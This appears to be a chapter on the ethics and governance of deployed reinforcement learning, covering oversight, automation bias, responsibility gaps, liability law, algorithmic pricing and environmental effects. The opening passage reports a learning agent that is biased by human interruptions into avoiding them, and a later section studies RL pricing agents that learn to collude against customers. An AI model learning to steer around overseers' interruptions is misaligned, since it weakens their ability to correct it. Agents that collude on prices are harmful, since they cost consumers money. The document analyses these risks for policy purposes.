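A system that keeps learning may learn from human overrides in ways its operators did not intend. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying them in from outside. When it rains, people switch it off and bring it in. Those interruptions lower its reward for going out, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. The paper shows that some standard RL algorithms avoid this bias in the long run and that others need modifying. Deployers should therefore ask whether a system learns from being overridden, and should mark overrides in the data so that engineers can treat them separately.

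### Too many decisions to review

Some systems make decisions far faster than people can check them. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day. If people reviewed one in 10,000 and spent a minute on each, the job would take 83 full-time reviewers. Random checks also miss rare faults. If one decision in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 200 a day will see one about every 50 days. In that time, a system of that size would make two million harmful decisions.

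People can still oversee such a system by setting its limits, choosing what triggers an alarm and deciding what to do after one. Software has to do the rest, including the first response to an alarm. If complaints double within an hour, for example, the software should freeze learning and restore the last good version before anyone investigates the cause.

Relying on alarms is arguably no longer human oversight, because people are monitoring a program that monitors another program, and an alarm responds only to what someone chose to measure. But requiring a person to approve every decision would be worse, because reviewers would end up clicking "approve" every few seconds. A deployer that cannot build the alarms and the fallback can simply turn off online learning and release tested versions instead.

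### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

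Experience only partly protects people from following a system's wrong suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The study was small and the radiologists were not treating real patients, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

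Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably not enough. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent the bias, which affects experts as well as novices.

Better systems are harder to oversee, because people trust them more and see fewer errors to practise on. Suppose a system that advises doctors makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and the doctors catch half, so ten get through. An improved version makes only two, but the doctors now catch just one mistake in ten, so on average 1.8 get through. Patients are much better off, but the doctors now prevent one error in every 5,000 recommendations instead of 50, and the hospital can no longer rely on them much as a safeguard.

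A hospital can measure how often its doctors catch a system's mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take few resources but may miss whether oversight works, with experiments, which take more and have to suit the setting. Standards for such tests were still in development when the paper was published. A hospital could put 60 faulty recommendations among realistic practice cases and count how many the doctors reject. If they reject 45, the catch rate is 75%, give or take 11 points. With a learning system, the hospital would have to repeat the test after major changes, because doctors' knowledge of where the system tends to go wrong goes out of date when its policy changes.

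## Accountability for decisions that nobody programmed

A hospital that uses a dosing system has to answer for the mistakes its doctors miss, even if it knows how many they catch. The family of a patient who received a harmful dose may want to know why the system recommended it and whether anyone is to blame, and they may want compensation.

When a reinforcement learning system gives a patient the wrong dose, the family may demand compensation, an explanation and someone to blame. Meeting one of these demands does not meet the others. An insurer can pay the family without anyone finding out why the dose was wrong, and an engineer can explain the dose in detail without being to blame for it. Blame is the hardest of the three to settle when the system learned a policy that nobody wrote.

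### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some of the harm done by learning machines is nobody's fault. His argument has five steps:

1. We can justly blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use. The manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual.
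3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what happens to it after delivery, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it well enough to control it.
4. Therefore, we cannot justly blame anyone for some of the harm that learning machines do.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so morality and law have to deal with the gap.

Matthias thought RL made the problem worse, because a system that learns while in use has to make mistakes to learn, and even a careful manufacturer cannot prevent them all. His example is a set of lifts that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which badly damages a business deal. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the average wait will fall to a minimum, but could not use that proof to predict how long a particular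 person will wait.

The third step requires more foresight than blame usually does. The manufacturer could not have known where each lift would go, but it could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited three minutes. People can fairly criticise it for leaving out such an obvious safeguard. The designers of Oralytics could not foresee each week's policy, but they knew that the worst it could do was send an unwelcome prompt. The gap therefore covers only harms that nobody could reasonably have ruled out in advance, which are rarer than Matthias suggests.

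### Three replies

One reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for choosing to deploy the system. Someone who leaves a flowerpot on a windy ledge cannot predict when it will fall or whom it will hit, but they chose to take the risk. Matthias partly anticipates this by conceding that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

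This reply fails if the risk was worth taking and the deployer took proper care, because deploying the system was then not wrong either. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, recount how the two compare such systems to bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller think society can tolerate such failures if it keeps the risk low, both overall and for each person, and makes failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for learning systems. The EU's missing technical standards support their objection.

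Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own reply is that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from a dispatch system |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone we can fairly blame | The system sends a driver into a flood that nobody foresaw |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A support worker cannot tell a driver why the offers dried up |
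| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A city runs its buses on a supplier's secret policy |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | Engineers think drivers' earnings are not their concern |

Learning is only one cause of these gaps. A large bureaucracy can produce them without any AI, because so many people contribute to each decision that no one person is clearly at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states whose private contractors could not or would not disclose why their welfare software had made errors. The fourth gap probably matters most in practice because it arises before anyone is hurt, when an engineer can still add the three-minute rule.

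A third reply is *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. It avoids Matthias's first step, because a person can owe money without deserving blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating legal changes like this as a complete solution. A company could pay each claim as a cost of doing business and never explain or change anything. Still, if the payments are large enough, preventing the harm costs less than paying for it.

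### Blaming the nearest person

People often blame someone who had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank and got it wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

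In March 2018, an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. Federal investigators found that the software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish argues that blaming such people, even when they are at fault, can hide others who had as much control or more.

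A doctor who approves an RL system's doses could easily be blamed for an error that the doctor was unlikely to catch. If a hospital knows that its doctors catch only one in ten faulty recommendations, it can hardly blame a doctor who misses one. Responsibility should rest with whoever has control, so the hospital should answer for relying on a safeguard that it knew to be weak.

### Pricing agents that learn to charge more

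Pricing software is a harder test of the replies to Matthias, because customers may lose money even when every seller's system works as intended. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two RL sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each seller's reward was its own profit. In every period, each seller saw both prices from the previous period and chose one of 15 possible prices. The sellers exchanged no messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

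They used *Q-learning*, a simple RL method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run value of charging price a after seeing the pair of prices s. After each period, the seller updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

R is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the learning rate α controls how much each result changes the estimate. There are 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 entries. The sellers at first chose prices at random and explored less over time. The discount factor was 0.95.

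Calvano and colleagues measured the result by comparing the average profit P with what the sellers would earn under ordinary competition and under a perfect cartel:

$$\Delta = \frac{P - P_{\text{competition}}}{P_{\text{cartel}} - P_{\text{competition}}}$$

Δ is 0% under full competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. With two sellers, it averaged 85% in the main experiment and stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

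The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases, the seller that cut first earned less profit than if it had never cut. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, Δ fell to 16%. They concluded that the sellers had learned to collude, which to an economist means keeping prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts.

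### Objections to the simulation

At middle settings, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years at five minutes per period, although prices began to rise much earlier. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new rivals, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates the experiment as weak positive evidence.

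The objection about speed is weaker for pricing agents built on language models, which need no long training in a particular market (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), these agents also collude and may do so sooner than RL sellers, but most experiments have used nearly identical agents in very simple markets.

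Another dispute concerns why prices stay high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between *genuine* collusion, which depends on punishment, and *spurious* collusion, in which sellers never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and saw the same high prices and apparent punishments. They then turned learning off, tested the finished policies, and concluded that the punishments deter only price cuts that no profit-seeking seller would choose. On their account, prices stay high because the sellers never try the cuts that would be profitable. The high prices therefore look robust, but it is now in doubt whether punishment sustains them, as it would in a cartel.

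### German petrol stations

Real markets provide some evidence too. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in measures such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified.

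Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise their study with Assad and colleagues in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They report that adopting algorithmic pricing raised a petrol station's margin by roughly 15%. Where two or three stations competed, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them had adopted it than if none had. Assad and colleagues found no increase in these small markets when only some stations adopted it. This difference is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because forecasting should also help a lone adopter.

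Stations in the study might have changed their pricing for reasons other than the software, and the researchers tried to correct for this by using each brand's overall adoption rate. They could not see the software, so their data don't show whether it used RL or whether competing stations had bought the same product. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm in the study.

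### Who answers for the high prices

Suppose the owners of three petrol stations never speak to one another, and each buys a different RL system and sets it to maximise profit. Each station's margin rises from 8 to 11 cents per litre. A driver who buys 50 litres pays €1.50 more, which is too little to sue over.

The three replies to Matthias do not settle this case. Each owner chose to deploy, but wanting more profit is not wrongful in itself. Each can explain the reward, but not why all three prices rose. A liability rule could make the owners pay, but someone would first have to decide what price they should have charged.

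Liability under competition law mostly depends on an agreement or some other coordination between firms. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's independent decision to use pricing software would not break the law in most countries. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm like an employee under the firm's control, so a firm remains responsible when its software sets an illegal price. The guidelines therefore close the responsibility gap only where the pricing is already illegal.

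Recent American laws and cases concern software or data that competitors share:

- In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.
- In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and could train its models only on such data that is at least a year old.
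- A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices between them.
- Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited competitors from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has made it easier to bring such cases to court.

None of these measures clearly reaches the three petrol stations, which share neither software nor private data.

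Calvano and colleagues note that regulators can test algorithms in a simulated market, which they cannot do with managers. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging any algorithm that punishes rivals' price cuts. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a test for such punishment could clear software that keeps prices just as high by other means. Testing the prices themselves would be safer, although a ban on high prices alone would amount to price control.

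A more modest duty would require sellers to test a learning system against copies of itself and other common algorithms before launch, then watch for margins that rise without a change in costs or demand. A seller who skipped the test or ignored the result would be at fault. But nobody knows the competitive price in a real market as exactly as in a simulation, so firms and regulators would argue about the threshold.

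### Explaining one decision in a sequence

It is easier to demand an explanation than to assign blame, but a decision made by an RL system takes more explaining than a single prediction. Suppose a driver is waiting in the city centre when a request comes in for an airport trip. The dispatch system gives the trip to a colleague who is further away and offers the driver a short local one, and the driver asks why.

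The company should first state the reward, which here is the total of fares across the fleet. The policy was never trained to share work evenly. The company should then say what the system saw: both drivers' positions, the time, the expected demand, and how many recent offers each driver had accepted. After that come the alternatives it compared and what it expected to follow from each:

| Assignment | Fares now | Expected fares in the next hour | Total |
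|---|---|---|---|
| Driver to the airport, colleague on the local trip | €48 | €30 | €78 |
| Colleague to the airport, driver on the local trip | €48 | €36 | €84 |

The immediate fares are equal, so the choice depends only on a forecast. The company might find that the forecast in the first row would have been €38 if the driver had accepted 90% of recent offers instead of 60%. That would have changed the decision, so the driver missed the airport trip because of their acceptance record.

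When several details jointly affect a choice, researchers can divide the credit among them using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that averages how much each detail changes the result over every order in which the details could be added. Suppose the driver's chance of getting the airport trip is 50% if the system has neither their position nor their record, 70% if it has only their position, 20% if it has only their record, and 10% if it has both. Position adds 20 points when it comes first and takes away 10 when it comes second, an average of +5. The record takes away 30 points when it comes first and 60 when it comes second, an average of −45. The two averages add up to −40, the full drop from 50% to 10%.

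*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between using such a method to explain an action, the rewards that actually follow from it, and the system's forecast of those rewards. The difference matters to the driver because a company could faithfully explain a forecast that is wrong. The computation needed for exact values also grows quickly, since 20 details have over a million combinations. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train a second model to estimate the values, and they note that the explanations have to change whenever the policy does.

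Even an accurate explanation of one choice can mislead. The driver may have turned down many offers because the system had been sending them poor ones for weeks. The system would then be withholding good trips because of a record its own earlier choices helped create. To find this out, the driver would need to see the offers from those weeks and the reward in use at the time. Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to preserve design choices such as the reward so that people can challenge them in court.

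Investigators of an accident may have a different question, which is whether the policy behaved as though it were aiming at the harm. Cano Córdoba proposes comparing the policy with the best and worst ones available:

$$\text{intention quotient} = \frac{p - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

Here p is the chance of the harm under the actual policy, and the other two are the lowest and highest chances under any policy. For example, if the safest policy would have hit a pedestrian with probability 0.02, the most dangerous one with 0.62 and the actual one with 0.14, the quotient is 0.2. The car was therefore probably not acting as though it meant to hit anyone. If the lowest and highest chances are nearly equal, no policy could have made much difference. The calculation needs a good model of the scene, and it cannot show which person should have trained the car better.

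### What the driver can demand

Three EU laws give the driver some right to an explanation:

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the driver can get |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Platform Work Directive | Any that an automated system makes or supports and that significantly affect platform workers | An explanation of the decision, and a human review |
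| AI Act, Article 86 | Ones based on most Annex III systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the first of these in a case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that sending someone a complex formula is not an explanation. A company may instead be able to explain the decision by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result. The 90% acceptance rate in the example above is an explanation of this kind, though it leaves out the reward and the expected later effects.

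The Platform Work Directive is more useful to the driver, and it also protects self-employed people. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their systems and the weight of each. If a driver asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the driver written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a decision violated the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

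In a country that missed the 2 December 2026 deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform until the national law takes effect.

Article 86 has no practical effect until the Annex III rules start in December 2027. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably matter less to platform drivers than to ordinary employees, such as warehouse staff whose shifts an RL system assigns.

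### Compensation when a product keeps learning

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Matthias's excuse for the lift manufacturer is therefore no defence against a claim for compensation. Manufacturers also cannot escape liability by showing that a product was safe when sold if the defect came from software or updates still under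 their control.

If learning changes a product substantially, the preamble treats it as new from that moment, and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again. This might also bring a dosing adviser sold in 2025 under the new rules, although no court has yet decided such a case.

Patients could rarely prove on their own what was wrong with a learned policy. Courts can therefore order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, provided the patient shows that this is likely.

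Manufacturers still do not have to pay if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. Countries may restrict this defence, but where it applies, it leaves some victims in a version of the responsibility gap Matthias described.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so neither the driver who lost the airport trip nor the motorist who overpaid for petrol could claim under it.

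The directive also places liability on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. A hospital that only uses the dosing adviser is not liable under it unless the hospital substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that users of AI were at fault, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A patient harmed because a hospital ignored the system's instructions must therefore rely on national law, and will usually have to prove the hospital's fault with whatever records the hospital kept.

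## Responsibility for effects on the environment

The EU's new product liability rules let people claim compensation for injuries and damaged property. The rules do not cover harm to the environment itself, such as a polluted river or a lost fish stock, so a deployer's responsibility for that harm needs another basis.

Company policies usually treat responsibility for environmental effects as "sustainability", a word that covers three different duties. A deployer may have to limit the energy and materials its RL system uses, limit the harm from whatever the system controls, and give weight to animals and ecosystems for their own sake. Meeting one duty does not mean meeting the others. A system that uses little enough energy to run on a laptop could still empty a fishery, and one that keeps the fishery productive for centuries might have an objective that counts fish only as catch.

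UNESCO's Recommendation asks states and businesses to assess a system's direct and indirect environmental effects over its whole life, including its carbon footprint, its energy use and the extraction of raw materials. The Recommendation favours precaution where nobody can show that a system will work as intended, and it rules out using AI where the environmental harm would be disproportionate. The EU expert group's guidelines also call for a critical look at energy use and the supply chain.

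Support for valuing nature for its own sake is weaker. UNESCO treats flourishing ecosystems as a value, but partly because humans and other living beings depend on them. The EU guidelines count "other sentient beings" and the environment as stakeholders, which suggests that their interests matter directly. However, the guidelines offer no way to weigh a fish's interests against a fishing crew's.

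| Duty | Example in office cooling | UNESCO | EU expert group | AI Act, for deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the system uses | Electricity for the controller's computing | Yes | Yes | Voluntary codes only |
| Limit harm from what it controls | The plant's electricity and water | Yes | Yes | Report serious harm, if the system is high-risk |
| Value nature for its own sake | Life in the river that supplies the water | In part | In part | No |

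### What the AI Act asks of deployers

The AI Act lists environmental protection among its purposes but imposes few environmental duties. The main one depends on the Act's definition of a *serious incident*. The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

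The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) confirms that providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Deployers must tell the provider, so a company using a high-risk system that poisoned a river would have to report this to the provider afterwards. It might not have to warn anyone beforehand because, according to the unofficial guide Agent Liability EU, the duty to give notice of a risk does not mention the environment.

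Even the duty to report would rarely apply to cooling or fishing, because an ordinary office cooling system is not high-risk and Annex III does not list fishing or conservation. General environmental law still applies, and a fleet cannot use a learned policy as an excuse for exceeding its legal quota.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling is a favourable case for RL because the harm is easy to measure and most mistakes are reversible. For example, an office that gets too warm can be comfortable again within two hours.

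Interest in the idea began in 2016, when Google reported that recommendations from a neural network had cut the energy it used to cool data centres by 40%. Critics later objected to the lack of peer review and the difficulty of reproducing the result, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The detailed evidence comes from trials of BCOOLER in two commercial buildings, described by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and they say their core RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. That is some reason to count the data-centre system as RL, which Rawat declines to do.

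BCOOLER's reward was the chiller plant's energy use with a minus sign in front. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds.
3. It discarded combinations likely to break a bound, leaving a margin where the networks disagreed.
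4. It usually chose the combination with the best predicted energy use, but sometimes tried an uncertain one to learn from it.

The building's own management system then ran its safety checks and could change the settings.

The exploration was essential because the old controller's settings had hardly varied. Although that controller had produced about ten times as much data, the networks could not learn from it what a change would do, so the team ended up training only on BCOOLER's own data. The exploration seems easy to justify, since BCOOLER kept within the building managers' limits about as reliably as the old controller did.

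To measure the savings, the researchers alternated the two controllers daily for three months and compared hours with similar weather and demand. This makes the savings of 9% and 13% more credible than figures from a simple before-and-after comparison. The savings were smaller in hot weather, when the equipment was running close to its maximum and there was less to optimise. The trials took place as the seasons changed, so savings over a full year in a hot city might be smaller. But the team had tuned the old controllers beforehand, so an average plant might save more.

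A later trial avoided exploring on live equipment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a commercial data centre's past records, then let it control the air-cooling units. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14–21% of cooling energy without breaking a safety limit. By the rule used earlier for patients, 2,000 hours without a violation are still compatible with a rate of about one a month. Cooling takes 30–40% of the energy in a typical data centre, so savings of this size would cut the centre's total use by roughly 4–8%.

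### Whether the savings are real

The controller's own computing probably uses little of the energy it saves. BCOOLER's networks had only 62 inputs, and a month of operation gave them about 10,000 examples. Suppose a plant draws 300 kilowatts on average and the controller saves 9% of that, or 27 kilowatts. A server running constantly at one kilowatt would use less than 4% of the saving. For a large language model trained with RL, by contrast, computing is the main source of environmental harm.

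Leaving water use out of the reward is a more serious omission. In some conditions BCOOLER learned to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. This saved electricity, but such towers cool by evaporating water. Money can also be a misleading measure of environmental effects. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports an 8% cut in energy cost, which could differ from the cut in energy use or carbon emissions if prices vary by the hour.

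Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, reviewed 28 studies of ways to control data centres. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation or on recorded workloads, and five used real equipment. None counted water use, the carbon emitted in making the equipment, or any added demand. However, one person coded the studies from their abstracts, so a few may have counted water use in the full text.

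Added demand matters because cheaper cooling makes computing cheaper, and customers may then buy more of it. Ullah and colleagues subtract this from the saving:

$$\text{net saving} = \left[E(\pi_0, \mu_0) - E(\pi, \mu_0)\right] - \left[E(\pi, \mu_\varepsilon) - E(\pi, \mu_0)\right], \qquad \mu_\varepsilon = \mu_0(1 + \varepsilon\delta)$$

E is the energy used, π₀ is the old controller and π is the new one. Demand is μ₀ before the change and με after it. The cost of computing falls by a fraction δ, and ε measures how strongly customers respond. At ε = 1, a 1% fall in cost raises demand by 1%.

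Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year, 35 of them for cooling. A 20% cut in cooling energy saves 7 gigawatt-hours and makes computing 3% cheaper.

| ε | Growth in computing | Net saving (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.0 |
| 1 | 3% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 9% | −1.4 |

Ullah and colleagues found no data to estimate ε, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. An operator is not obviously to blame for the extra demand, since customers may use the computing for something valuable. But an operator misleads the public if it reports the full 7 gigawatt-hours as a cut in its footprint or uses that figure to justify a larger site. It should publish the site's total electricity and water use each year next to any claimed saving.

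The operator should also check whether it needs RL, because an RL system that outperforms an old rule-based controller may not outperform a simpler improvement. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* points out that research on data-centre cooling has neglected classical optimisation, which is easier to inspect.

### Fishing quotas and failing ecosystems

Wild populations are a much harder case because nobody can measure a fish stock every five minutes, and a stock that collapses may never recover. Almost all the evidence on using RL for managing wild populations comes from simulations.

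In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set yearly fishing quotas, with the catch as its reward. The known best policy for this fishery model is to stop fishing whenever the stock is below a certain level and to catch the surplus whenever it is above. Without being given the model, the agent learned nearly the same rule and caught about as much, while leaving slightly more fish in the sea.

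The researchers then compared the agent's advice with the history of Argentine hake, whose stock declined markedly between 1986 and 2014 while fleets cut their catches only slowly. The agent would have set lower quotas throughout and eventually closed the fishery. No one knows whether the hake would have recovered. Crews would also have lost income under a closure, and a reward based on total catch does not measure that loss separately.

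Another of their agents managed an ecosystem in slowly worsening conditions. Past a *tipping point*, the ecosystem would suddenly drop into a poor state from which recovery was expensive. A simple rule that offset each year's deterioration left the ecosystem close to that point, and random shocks eventually pushed most of the simulated ecosystems past it. The agent spent heavily at first to move away from the tipping point, and by about the 200th step its yearly results were better than the rule's. In three of 100 runs, the ecosystem degraded so far that the agent stopped trying to save it.

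The choice of reward also matters when an RL system selects land to protect. Daniele Silvestro and colleagues built CAPTAIN, an RL system that picks areas for nature reserves within a limited budget, and described it in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (2022). In simulations, it saved more species than choosing areas at random or by the number of species in them. On data about Madagascar's trees, it met conservation targets more reliably than Marxan, a widely used planning program. But when the researchers rewarded CAPTAIN for the total area protected, it protected more land and lost more species. Governments have agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030, and a government that used this target as a reward could meet it but lose species that a different choice of areas would have saved.

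### When fishing to extinction is "optimal"

BCOOLER's designers had the system look ahead over a short fixed period instead of discounting future rewards, partly because building managers found that easier to understand. The choice hardly matters for cooling, since most effects fade within hours, but it can matter greatly for a forest or a fishery, where effects last much longer.

With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a benefit of 100 in fifty years counts as 100 × 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7 today, compared with 60.5 at a factor of 0.99. The length of a time step also matters, because a factor of 0.99 applied daily reduces a benefit one year away to 2.6% of its value.

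Colin Clark's *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973) shows that an owner maximizing discounted profit may do best to destroy a wildlife stock completely if the discount rate is sufficiently higher than the stock's maximum growth rate and even the last animals can be caught at a profit. In a reinforcement learning system, a discount factor γ applied once a year corresponds to a yearly discount rate of (1 − γ)/γ, which is 5.3% at γ = 0.95 and 1.0% at γ = 0.99.

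Suppose a company owns 1,000 whales, each worth 1 when caught, and the population can grow by at most 3% a year. The company could catch them all now, or take the 30 extra whales each year forever, starting next year.

| Policy | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch all 1,000 now | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Catch 30 a year for ever | 570 | 2,970 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, a company that owns an entire whale population earns more by killing all the whales and investing the money in something that grows faster. Competition does not cause this, because no other company can hunt those whales. An RL system that learned this policy would not be malfunctioning.

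Clark's result depends on hunting costs, prices and the value placed on living whales. If the last whales cost more to find than they sell for, the company stops before catching them all, though the survivors may be too few to recover. If rarity pushes up the price, extinction becomes more likely. The result also assumes that a living whale is worth nothing. If the reward valued each living whale at about 2.3% of its sale price every year, keeping the whales would be worth as much as catching them, even with a discount factor of 0.95.

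A fixed planning period can do similar damage. Fish still alive after the last step add nothing to the reward, so a policy trained over 30 simulated years may catch all the remaining fish in the final year unless the designer assigns a value to the stock left at the end.

### Discounting future people's interests

Economists have argued about the right discount rate for decades, most publicly over climate change. Many start from a formula that goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

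$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

The discount rate r has two parts. *Pure time preference*, ρ, is how much less a person's well-being counts merely because it comes later. The other part, ηg, reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer, where g is the growth of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

The British government's *Stern Review* (2006) and its critic William Nordhaus chose very different discount rates, equivalent to discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.95 respectively.

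| | ρ | η | g | r | γ | Present value of 100 in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.986 | 50 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.948 | 7 |

Ramsey thought it indefensible to give later well-being less weight, and it is hard to see why someone's date of birth should matter more than their place of birth. Stern set ρ, the rate at which future well-being is discounted, just above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. Nordhaus replied that a discount rate should fit how people actually save and invest. A rate near zero can also require large sacrifices from people alive now for the sake of many future generations, most of whom may be better off.

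The argument from growth is sounder for money than for nature, because richer descendants cannot buy back an extinct species. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson argued in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008) that nature's value should rise as it becomes scarcer relative to other goods, which offsets some or all of the discounting.

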